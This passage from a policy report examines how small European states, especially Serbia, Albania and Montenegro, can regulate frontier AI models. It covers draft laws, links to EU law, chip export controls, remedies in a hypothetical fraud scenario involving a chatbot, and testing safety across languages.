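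Toskić Cvetinović also says that some provisions of Serbia's AI law lack safeguards found in both the EU's AI Act and Serbia's data protection law, including for sensitive data on health and social welfare. The government is amending the data protection law too, and the draft put to public debate would restrict people's rights when an organisation processes their data for AI. She sees a "coordinated intention" to lower protection, though the government could say that it is following the EU, which has also been considering looser data rules for AI. The data protection law is the main tool Serbians have now when a company trains a model on their posts. Weakening it before the AI law is working could leave them with less protection than they had in 2024, when the commissioner objected to Meta's policy.

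The ministry presents the law as regulating risks, not the technology. According to *Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026), a report by the broadcaster B92, Marija Gnjatović, a state secretary in the science ministry, argued in June that Serbia needs the law because every sector now uses AI, and said that a human would always make the final decision. In August she stressed protecting health and safety and supporting start-ups, according to *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026) in the daily Blic. NALED adds that Serbia's 2023 ethical guidelines can't be used to punish abuse. These are good reasons to have a law, but they don't answer the objection about who controls the agency.

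The business group NALED, by contrast, wants start-ups to get quick and, where possible, free access to the agency's "sandbox", a controlled environment for testing new systems. It presented the draft at an event for StarTech, an $8 million project it runs with Philip Morris International. A founder there warned that rules without incentives could slow innovation.

The European Commission may be Partners Serbia's strongest ally. Đorđević Šušić expects the government to send the law to the EU for approval, and the Commission could ask for a more independent agency before it pays out the Growth Plan money.

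### Albania's bill

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital services, wrote the country's AI bill. It put the bill out for consultation from 29 May to 26 June 2026 and held two public meetings. AKSHI asked the public only two questions in its *Modeli për dokumentin konsultativ* (2026). It asked whether the bill banned certain uses of AI, which readers could find out from the bill itself, and whether any other provisions needed changing.

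Këshilli i Ministrave (Albania's Council of Ministers) says in the first footnote of its draft AI law, *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*, that the bill is fully aligned with the EU's AI Act. The bill copies the 2024 version of the Act, which the European Parliament voted to amend on 16 June, halfway through Albania's consultation. The bill would therefore need updating to be fully aligned when it becomes law.

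It is unclear how far the bill covers frontier models. AKSHI's list of the bill's contents includes bans, high-risk systems, testing, market surveillance and sanctions, but not rules for general-purpose models. If the bill leaves those rules out, calling it "fully aligned" is an exaggeration. The omission would still be sensible, since the Commission will supervise those models once Albania joins the EU.

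The choice of supervisor is harder to defend. AKSHI's *Relacion*, the explanatory report on the bill, lists AKSHI first among the bodies that would apply the law, which also include a market surveillance authority and the data protection commissioner. AKSHI would thus coordinate the supervision of AI while building and running AI systems for the government. In February, Vox News' *After the corruption scandal, the SP proposes the 'privatization' of the NAKSHI* (2026) reported that, a few weeks after a crackdown on an alleged criminal group at the head of the agency, a governing-party MP wanted to move its tenders to a part-private company.

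In December 2025, two civil society groups, the Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH) and the Tirana research centre SCiDEV, recommended transitional measures for AI that didn't depend on a full law, as well as long-term ones (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025). Albania's parliament took up the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2026, the public broadcaster RTSH reported (Armando Meta, *Ratifikimi i Konventës për Inteligjencën Artificiale, deputetja Luarasi denoncon në Kuvend fushatat*, 2026).

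### Diella, the AI "minister"

Albania's government began using AI for sensitive work well before it had an AI bill. Diella started as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents and services on the state's online portal. The government counts 3.2 million users, more than Albania's population, so the figure presumably includes emigrants or counts some people twice. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the cabinet. Scan TV's *Digital transformation of candidate countries* reports that it was to be responsible for decisions on public tenders, which Rama said would guarantee "full transparency and the elimination of corruption".

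AKSHI, the agency in Tirana that would coordinate enforcement of the AI law, also developed Diella, the system that was meant to rid public contracts of corruption. It built Diella with Microsoft, reportedly on OpenAI's models.

The first legal objections were to the title of minister. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and software isn't eligible. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree avoided part of the problem by making Rama legally responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

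To challenge a decision based on Diella's scoring, a losing bidder needs to know which criteria Diella applied and which official approved the result. A corrupt official could also influence the outcome earlier by writing the tender so that only one company qualifies, and even a system that scored every bid perfectly would not detect this.

Even if Albania copied all of the AI Act, the strictest duties might not apply to Diella, the country's best-known AI system, depending on how Albania uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to welfare benefits, hiring and border control, but not the award of public contracts. Albania would have to add procurement to its own list to cover that use.

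### A request that Meta did not answer

Fjorida Ballauri, an Albanian legal scholar, tested whether new rights work against a foreign company. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Data Protection Challenges for Non-EU Citizens* (Ballauri, 2026) describes a formal request sent to Meta on 12 July 2025 under Albania's GDPR-style law. The request covered what data from before 2024 Meta still held, why and for how long it kept the data, who had received it and whether Meta had used it for profiling. The law gives a company 30 days to reply, but Meta did not respond.

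This was one request to one company, and it doesn't show what would happen if Albania's data protection commissioner took up the case. The result is still discouraging for anyone drafting an AI law, because Meta didn't answer a simple letter even though Albania's data protection law carries far higher fines than Serbia's AI draft.

Few people may try, judging by an online survey of 178 Albanians that Ballauri also conducted. It found limited awareness of data rights, low trust in the institutions meant to protect them and widespread uncertainty about how AI systems profile people. The sample was not representative, with women making up 61 per cent and people aged 26 to 40 nearly half, so the results are only a rough guide to the country.

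### North Macedonia, Bosnia, Kosovo and Montenegro

North Macedonia had no AI law or national AI strategy in September 2025, according to *Aligning North Macedonia's AI Policy with the EU* (Brown, 2025), a review written for the European Policy Institute in Skopje. The state innovation fund had begun work on a strategy with the government in 2021, but this had produced little. A draft strategy for information technology up to 2030 mentioned AI as an emerging technology.

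The country had still spent more than €6 million on 48 AI projects since 2018 without producing one working system in the public sector, according to a State Audit Office finding that Brown cites. A duty to document and test systems before using them might have exposed some of these failures earlier.

Brown recommends a new AI law for North Macedonia, modelled on the EU's, with either the data protection agency or a new body as supervisor. The agency already lacks staff, money and equipment, but it has some powers it could use now. The country's data protection law lets people ask how an automated decision about them works and lets the agency demand information. These powers are better suited to individual decisions, such as loan applications, than to the risk of a frontier model attacking power stations.

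Bosnia and Herzegovina did not have even a draft AI law in July 2026, according to KOHA. Enes Čengić, a court-appointed IT expert there, told Radio Free Europe that banning AI would be like forbidding him to use one of the languages he speaks, but that the law could regulate AI. He also warned that text typed into a chatbot may stay on a company's servers. Bosnia could realistically start with a rule for civil servants, since each institution could adopt one without waiting for parliament.

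Kosovo and Montenegro had no AI law in July either. Montenegro, which could join the EU by 2028, needs a stand-by act more urgently than a complete copy of the AI Act.

### Moldova and Ukraine

Moldova had an AI strategy but no AI law when Scan TV compared candidate countries around the end of 2025, and its government has since concentrated on its draft platform law. Putting platforms first makes sense given the interference in Moldova's elections. Although this approach places no duty on the developers whose models may generate disinformation, the platforms that spread it are easier to identify.

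In 2023 Ukraine's digital ministry set out a plan to begin with guidance, voluntary codes and a testing environment for companies, and to pass a binding law later. Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reported in June that work had begun on that law, the country's first on AI.

*Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), a draft from May 2026, shows what a Ukrainian AI law might contain, though it may not be the government's own version. It covers AI systems and providers of general-purpose models, and provides for supervision of both in Ukraine. Ukraine is a much larger market than any Balkan candidate, so companies would have more reason to take its rules seriously. Ukraine would still need people who can understand model evaluations, and its government also needs those people for other work.

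### The candidates compared

| Country | Latest known stage | Proposed supervisor | Duty on a foreign provider of a frontier model | Could the country enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Working draft, October 2026 | New agency whose director the government appoints | Yes: registration, documentation, training summary and a local representative | Weakly: low fines, or a ban that would hurt users |
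| Albania | Bill, consultation closed in June 2026 | AKSHI, with other authorities | Unclear; no model rules in the list of contents | Doubtful, given Meta's silence under the data protection law |
| North Macedonia | No AI law, July 2026 | Undecided in 2025 | None | Nothing to enforce |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | No draft, July 2026 | None | None | Nothing to enforce |
| Kosovo | No AI law, July 2026 | Not settled | None | Nothing to enforce |
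| Montenegro | No AI law, July 2026 | Not settled | None until it joins the EU | After accession, through the Commission |
| Moldova | AI strategy; platform law first | Not settled | None in its AI strategy | Nothing to enforce |
| Ukraine | Drafting under way, June 2026 | Not settled | Yes, in the May 2026 text | Untested, but it has a larger market |

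## How do the rules reach small states that are not joining the EU?

Countries that are not negotiating EU membership have no accession deadline, but several in Europe are tied to EU law in other ways. These ties differ mainly in how much choice they leave each country in adopting EU rules.

| Countries | Tie to EU law | Would it bring in the AI Act? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | European Economic Area (EEA) | Yes, with adaptations | Not yet part of the EEA Agreement |
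| Switzerland | Separate agreements by subject | No | Writing its own, narrower law |
| Andorra, San Marino | Association agreement | Probably, at a later stage | Awaiting ratification |
| Monaco, Vatican City | Narrow agreements, such as on using the euro | No | No wider agreement in sight |

Small states on other continents have no such tie. They can copy EU law if they like it, or work with each other.

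### The EEA: EU law without a vote

The EEA Agreement, in force since 1994, extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In return, they take over the laws that govern that market. A new EU law reaches them in four steps:

1. The EU adopts the law. Experts from the three countries can advise the Commission while it drafts, but the countries have no vote in the European Parliament or the Council.
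2. The EEA Joint Committee adds the law to the Agreement. The committee consists of representatives of the three countries and the EU, and it decides by consensus, as the European Commission explains.
3. National parliaments give their consent where their constitutions require it.
4. Each country gives the law effect at home.

In principle, any of the three can refuse at the second step. The EU can then suspend the part of the Agreement that the law affects, for all three countries, which gives them a strong reason not to refuse. They can't rewrite the law either. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, which reproduces a Norwegian ministry's note from December 2024, says that Norway must adopt the AI Act as it stands, apart from adaptations that the Joint Committee agrees to.

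The process is also slow. On 1 October 2025, 615 EU legal acts were waiting to enter the Agreement, according to the EEA Council's *Progress report of the EEA Joint Committee* (2025). The AI Act is still outside it, according to a ministry note updated on 12 November in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). The note gives no firm date for Norway's own AI law, which the Norwegian government had planned in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* to have in force from late summer 2026. The GDPR took much less time, entering the Agreement in July 2018, less than two months after it began to apply in the EU.

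One difficulty is deciding who would supervise the companies. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, but the three countries have their own supervisor for EEA law, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, and have not simply handed such powers to an EU institution. The Norwegian ministry recognised in 2024 that the Joint Committee would have to adapt this part of the Act. One precedent is the EU's law on crypto-assets, for which the Commission proposed the arrangement already used in financial services, which divides the work between the EU's supervisors and the EFTA authority.

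A Commission regulation of July 2026, described in Europalov's November note, sets out how the Commission may evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access to the model, forbid the provider to log what the testers do, and bring in independent experts. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case.

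The ministry expects the regulation to have little effect in Norway, because few or no Norwegian companies provide such models. That is a fair estimate of the burden on industry, but it does not cover the effect on users. Until the Act is added to the Agreement, a company ordered to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU could keep offering it in Norway, as it could in Montenegro. After that, the Commission's order should also apply in Norway, by whatever route the Joint Committee chooses.

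Norway is consulting on changes to an AI law it has not yet adopted. Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reports that the government opened a consultation on 30 October on the EU's 2026 amendments, which took effect there on 27 July. The government has chosen the communications authority, Nkom, as supervisor, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*.

Policing and border control fall outside the EEA Agreement, so the ministry's starting point in 2024 was that the Act's provisions on law enforcement would not apply through the Agreement, even if the Act were fully incorporated. Norway would have to decide separately whether to adopt the Act's limits on facial recognition by police.

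### Switzerland writes a narrower law

Swiss voters voted against joining the EEA in 1992, and the country has since dealt with the EU through separate agreements, none of which obliges it to adopt the AI Act. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention instead and to change Swiss law only where the treaty requires it.

OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss federal communications office, describes a planned act with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. General rules will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, and other changes will go into the laws for each sector, such as health or transport. The law firm Homburger had expected the draft by the end of 2026, but OFCOM now gives spring 2027 for the public consultation. Parliament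 must then debate the bill, and opponents can force a referendum, so it is unlikely to take effect before the end of the decade.

So far the Swiss government has produced a survey of federal offices' work on AI and a guide to help companies write voluntary codes of conduct. Funding is limited. *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (Swiss IT Magazine, 2026) links to the magazine's September report that the administration had dropped two planned measures from its AI strategy, for which it had 2 million francs.

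OFCOM's outline places no duties on developers of frontier models, so Swiss users would still depend on what companies do for larger markets. This may be sensible for a country of nine million people, since Switzerland can enforce rules on its own banks and hospitals far more easily than on OpenAI.

The AI Act already applies to Swiss developers who offer their models in the EU. In September 2025, two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they designed with the Act's transparency duties in mind. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the approximation $C \approx 6ND$. That is just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Apertus is an example of the de facto Brussels effect in a small state, although its developers were public institutions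 with little reason to resist the EU's rules.

Switzerland may have more influence by hosting an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 than by passing laws. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government rejected a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the aim.

### Andorra and San Marino wait for their agreement

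Andorra and San Marino began negotiating an association agreement with the EU in 2015. It would give them access to the single market in exchange for adopting the relevant EU law, much as the EEA does. The two countries would phase in this law because their administrations are small, according to *EU/Andorra and San Marino Association Agreement* (2026), a summary of the European Parliament's report by the German party Partei des Fortschritts.

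The European Parliament backed the agreement in a February 2026 resolution, by 552 votes to 24 with 75 abstentions (European Parliament, *EU/Andorra and San Marino Association Agreement*, 2026). The talks had stalled over issues including the Catalan translation and Bulgaria's concerns about a bank in San Marino, according to alto.ad's *EU Council Approves Andorra-San Marino Association Agreement Text* (2026). In July the Council adopted the decision allowing the EU to sign the agreement and apply it provisionally (Council of the European Union, *Early Warning*, 2026).

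Some headlines reported that decision as the signing. La Veu Lliure's *Andorra and San Marino prepare to sign EU association agreement* (2026) gave an expected signing date between late September and mid-October, with ratification to follow. Andorra will also hold a referendum after the European Parliament formally approves the agreement, but its government would not set the referendum date in advance.

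The agreement probably doesn't contain the AI Act yet. Negotiators settled the text at the end of 2023, and the EU published the Act in July 2024, so the parties would have to add it later. Andorra could ratify the agreement in 2027 and still wait years for the Act, as Norway has.

Monaco negotiated with the EU alongside Andorra and San Marino until 2023, when its talks were suspended. Vatican City has its own decree on AI, in force since January 2025, which governs how its offices use the technology.

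### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members include all of the Western Balkan six except Kosovo. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries anywhere in the world can join the treaty.

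The convention places duties on states, which must then regulate whoever uses AI. A state that ratifies it must:

- make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including equality, privacy and personal autonomy;
- require transparency and make someone accountable for harm to these rights;
- give people the information they need to challenge a decision and an effective way to complain;
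- see that risks are assessed and reduced throughout a system's life;
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

As Homburger points out, the convention requires states to assess whether they need specific rules. It bans nothing itself, sets no threshold for computing power, and has no separate duties for frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

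The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The second option still obliges the state to act, but gives it much more freedom to decide how.

Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025. The EU chose the first option, but its declaration, printed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, says it will implement this through the AI Act, for AI systems placed on the market or used "in the European Union". The EU's ratification therefore gives a user in Montenegro no protection beyond the AI Act. It also partly supports Almada and Radu's worry that the EU would fit the treaty to the AI Act, at least for the EU's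 own duties, though other states can still go further.

Small states have been quick to sign. Irish Tech News reported that Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino were among the first signatories. Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Uruguay followed, then Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025, North Macedonia in May 2026 and Albania in June. Albania's signature brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but Serbia had not signed.

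Ratification has been much slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and by the end of June no one else had. The treaty enters into force at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. For the treaty to be in force by early December, four more parties would have had to ratify by the end of August. Albania's parliament took it up only in September, and Switzerland is still drafting the law it needs, so the treaty is very probably not in force yet.

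Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will review how states carry it out. No court can order a state to comply with it, although a person whose rights a government violated could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty would mainly help people in Albania or North Macedonia hold their own authorities to account. For instance, it could strengthen the case for putting a police camera network under independent supervision. It would not give their governments any new way to compel an American company.

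### Few countries have copied the AI Act

Outside Europe, the de jure Brussels effect has been weak. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a survey while Brazil's AI bill was on its way to the lower house. Bologa found that Peru had two laws that echo the AI Act but doubtful means of enforcing them, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK had chosen lighter approaches.

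Bologa gives three reasons. The Act is so complicated that even EU lawyers struggle with it. The EU also legislated before international bodies had agreed on an approach, whereas governments already broadly agreed on the need to protect privacy when the GDPR spread. Finally, companies must pay for much of the compliance work before they sell anything, which discourages countries from copying the Act if they hope to attract AI firms.

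Laws passed in 2025 and 2026 change this only a little. Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025 that bans some uses and sorts systems by risk, and Vietnam adopted a risk-based law the following month. Both laws borrow from the EU, but neither country is small. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, so the number of countries seriously imitating the EU has risen by perhaps one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the most interesting case for frontier models. Bologa stresses how light it is, with no compulsory outside audit and fines of at most 30 million won (about €21,000). That is close to the highest fine in Serbia's draft. But the Korean act also requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks, under rules that use the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and it requires big foreign companies to appoint a local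 representative. Korea's experience could show whether companies will comply with a law that carries tiny fines in order to stay in a valuable market. If they don't, they are unlikely to comply with a similar law in Serbia, where the market is much smaller.

The survey also shows that adoption depends heavily on the EU's leverage. New Zealand and Singapore have populations similar to Norway's, but unlike Norway they have no obligation to adopt the Act, and both have declined to do so.

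### What small states have built together

Small states that can't influence a company may still save work by sharing it with each other. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore founded at the United Nations in 1992, has more than 100 members, most with fewer than ten million people. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States* through the forum's digital branch. The playbook collects members' experience of writing AI strategies, training officials, finding data and governing AI with few staff.

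The playbook is voluntary advice, mostly on how a government can use AI well. It would help the ministry in Skopje that has spent years on an AI strategy more than it would help someone harmed by a chatbot. It also includes no mechanism for small states to bargain with companies together, although their larger combined market would give them more leverage.

Joint testing may be more useful for safety. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. Companies have little commercial reason to do this for languages with few speakers. The Western Balkan six could run a similar exercise in Albanian, Macedonian and their other languages without anyone's permission or a new law. A public report of the failures would also reach the developers,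 who might fix them for everyone.

Small states have more formal weight at the United Nations, where each has one vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality, and it reports on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. Estonia and El Salvador were chosen to chair the dialogue, a meeting of governments and other participants planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

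The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Through the UN, small states can outvote the country where most frontier developers are based, but the panel can't inspect a model, and its reports are not binding. It could still give a government without its own specialists an assessment of frontier risks that doesn't come from a company.

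### American chip controls decide who gets computing power

The United States also has rules that affect small states directly. It restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, mainly to keep them from China's military and AI developers. The restrictions also affect other countries because buyers there could resell the chips or rent them out.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted all countries into three tiers.

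| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Norway, New Zealand, Ireland and Germany | Almost no limits |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Switzerland, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova and the Western Balkan six | Licences and a cap for each country |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and Macau | Almost no exports |

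Only ten EU members were in the top tier. Croatia, Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier with Montenegro and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, a score that combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the precision of its calculations. The basic cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million points for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for AI, scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed

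$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

A government could raise its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States, and approved companies could import more. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year didn't count towards the cap.

The cap would hardly have mattered for the Balkans. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips are enough to load the model, though serving many users would take more. North Macedonia's government could have bought 18 chips without coming near the limit. The cap would have mattered more to Switzerland, because it has a national supercomputer with over 10,000 comparable chips and companies that might want to build large data centres.

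The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to send middle-tier countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. People there could still have used the models over the internet. Open-weight models were exempt.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

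That left the older licensing rules, last widened substantially in October 2023. They required licences for advanced chips going to China and some forty other countries. Moldova and Armenia were on the list, but Switzerland and the Western Balkan six were not. The rules also covered companies headquartered in an embargoed country, wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm building a data centre in Serbia would have needed a licence, but a Serbian firm would not.

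Since then the US government has promoted exports as well as restricting them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support "full-stack" packages, in which American companies sell a foreign buyer chips, models and applications together, with help from federal lenders. In November 2025 the US government licensed shipments of Nvidia chips for a large data centre in Armenia, a country of about three million people, a few months after the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI.

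These policies determine who can own powerful chips and on what terms. A licence may require a data centre to guard against theft or keep out Chinese customers, but it doesn't require the models running there to refuse dangerous requests or give a user in Yerevan the right to complain. People can also use frontier AI on a phone, so a country is exposed to it even without its own data centre. Giving a small state's regulator a few dozen chips to test open models in the local language would probably help users more than a cap of 50,000 chips.

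## Who can act when a frontier model does harm in a small state?

Suppose a fraudster uses an American company's chatbot to write text messages impersonating two banks, one in Split, Croatia, and one in Podgorica, Montenegro, and to build a fake login page for each. The company also makes the model behind the chatbot, which is in the EU's systemic-risk tier. Forty customers in each country, none of whom has ever used the chatbot, enter their passwords and lose €3,000 each, a total of €120,000 per country.

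| Step | Croatia | Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the company tell? | The AI Office, if the loss is a "serious incident", and perhaps Croatian authorities | Nobody in Montenegro |
| Who can demand its safety documents? | The AI Office | Nobody |
| Who can order a change to the model? | The AI Office | Nobody, though a change made for the EU may help |
| Who can fine it under an AI law? | The AI Office | Nobody |
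| Whom can a victim sue? | The fraudster, the bank or the AI company | The same three, but it is harder to collect from the company |

### Reporting the fraud

The banks and the police would probably hear of the fraud first. Under *Article 55*, the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The definition in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) includes incidents that lead directly or indirectly to serious harm to property. It sets no minimum amount, and lawyers could argue about whether an emptied bank account counts as harm to property. If the company decides that it does, the company has 15 days to report under the Code of Practice. California's law would not help, because its threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

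So the fraud might go unreported even in Croatia. A company that did report it might include the Montenegrin losses for completeness. If the fraudster had attacked only the bank in Podgorica, the company would have less reason to report the fraud to Brussels.

Victims can also complain themselves, but the EU's complaint routes suit them badly. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain about a breach of the Act, and complaints about a chatbot like this one go to the AI Office. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A victim in Split therefore can't use it to argue that the company failed to reduce the model's risks. She would have to find a breach of the rules on AI systems, such as a missing mark on AI-generated content, even though that isn't why she lost her savings.

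Complaints about the model duties have a separate route, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open only to firms that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. A software firm in Podgorica that sells such a system in the EU could perhaps use it, since the conditions concern where the model is on the market, not where the complainant is based. But few small firms will want to accuse a supplier they depend on, because they have to give their name and, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the supplier can get access to the file.

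A victim in Podgorica might be able to use the general complaints tool. The form has a field for the country where the incident occurred, and Article 85 doesn't require the complainant to live in the EU. But the AI Office might reject her complaint because the Act doesn't protect people in Montenegro. She would also have to write in an official EU language. That is easy for her because Croatian is one and is very similar to Montenegrin, but harder for an Albanian speaker in Tirana.

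The complaint is probably still worth sending. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate model providers on its own initiative, so it could use her complaint as a tip even if she has no right to a decision. Someone inside the company could send a better-informed tip through the anonymous channel that PPC Land describes for people who work with model providers. An employee who saw the fraud in the company's abuse logs could report both halves of it.

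### Who can investigate, order changes and fine

Croatia's own authorities can only send the AI Office a reasoned request to act, because this chatbot runs on its maker's own model. They would have more power if the bank had built its own assistant on the American model and that assistant had leaked the passwords. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers over AI systems, which include access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code.

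Prosecutors in both countries can pursue the fraudster. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let Croatian judicial authorities order many online service providers to hand over data through a representative in the EU, normally within ten days. These rules probably cover a chatbot that stores its users' conversations. Montenegro's prosecutors would usually have to ask the United States for legal assistance, which can take months.

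Croatia also has a new crime of endangering life or property with an AI system. According to Mendusic Skugor in *AI Legislative Guide*, the offence covers developing, testing and supervising a system as well as using it. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the offence causes death, serious injury or great damage. In principle, a Croatian prosecutor could charge a developer's staff, but it would be very difficult to prove that someone in San Francisco caused a theft in Split. Montenegrin prosecutors can use the ordinary offences of fraud and computer fraud, which should be enough to convict the fraudster if the police can find him.

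Montenegro's other laws give its regulators little power over the AI company. Consumer inspectors deal with how a business treats its customers, and the victims were never customers of the AI company. The data protection agency could ask what data the company holds about them, but the fines under the 2008 law were tiny, and the fraudster, not the company, chose to misuse the data.

### How the victims could get their money back

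The best chance of getting the money back is through the bank. EU law generally requires a bank to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Montenegro had to bring its payment rules close to the EU's before joining the Single Euro Payments Area in 2024, so customers in Podgorica probably have a similar claim. In both countries, the bank may argue that typing a password into a fake page was gross negligence.

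Suing the AI company would be much harder because the victims would have to show that it was at fault and that its fault caused the loss. The arbitration clause in its terms of use doesn't bind them, since they never accepted those terms. The law on this is similar in the two countries because both based their modern rules on a 1978 Yugoslav law. A Croatian lawyer interviewed in tportal's *Tko je kriv kad AI napravi štetu?* (2026) said that the provider, the firm using the system, the user or several of them together could be liable for damage caused by AI. She warned that proof could be so complicated that court-appointed experts would play a central role.

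The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so they would probably not help the customers in Split.

Croatia and Montenegro differ more once a victim has won in court. A Croatian judgment is enforceable across the EU, including in Ireland, where several American AI companies have subsidiaries. A victim with a Montenegrin judgment might have to ask a Californian court to recognise it. The company could contest that, so hardly anyone would go through the process for €3,000.

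### When a correction in Brussels helps Podgorica

If the AI Office made the company retrain the model to refuse this kind of request, the bank's customers in Podgorica would be safer as soon as the new version came out. Most new filters would protect them too, because a filter against misuse has to work wherever the fraudster is.

A narrower correction could miss them, for example if the company trained a filter on the names of EU banks or tested it only in official EU languages. The filter would probably still catch messages in Montenegrin, because the language is so similar to Croatian, but it might not catch a message in Albanian to customers of a bank in Tirana. If the fraudster attacked only Montenegrin or Albanian banks and nobody told the AI Office, there would be no correction to share.

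### Do the safeguards work in Balkan languages?

Studies of larger languages show that a model's safeguards can vary a lot between languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tested models with matching prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. One model scored 14 out of 100 for safety on prompts about kidnapping in Spanish and 64 in French. Another scored at least 96 in all five languages. So a developer can largely close the gap, at least in languages with plenty of training data. The results may not hold for today's frontier models, because the models tested were small or medium-sized open models from 2024.

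*Schützen* (2026) is more relevant to the Balkans. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, in Bulgarian and German, though some in only one language. These models are already old. The researchers collected 47,736 responses per language, 3,978 from each of 12 models. They classed each response as safe or unsafe, then labelled how the model had responded. Bulgarian is closely related to Macedonian, so a regulator in Skopje could adapt much of this method.

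*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents what the researchers describe as the first publicly available set of safety test prompts for Albanian. The set has 2,951 prompts in 11 categories, such as self-harm, violence and radicalization, and the researchers provide it on request. Each prompt has an English translation, so a tester can give a model the same request in both languages and compare the answers.

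This would not cost much. Running every prompt in both languages produces 5,902 answers. If a person spent a minute on each, one model would take about 98 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The categories have 268 prompts on average, so if a model answered 90 per cent of them safely, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{268}} \approx 0.036$$

or about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to find a gap like the one between Spanish and French, but not one of 2 points. A public authority in Tirana or Pristina could do this now, and ask a local bank's fraud team to write extra prompts about fake messages and login pages.

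### How many people are watching

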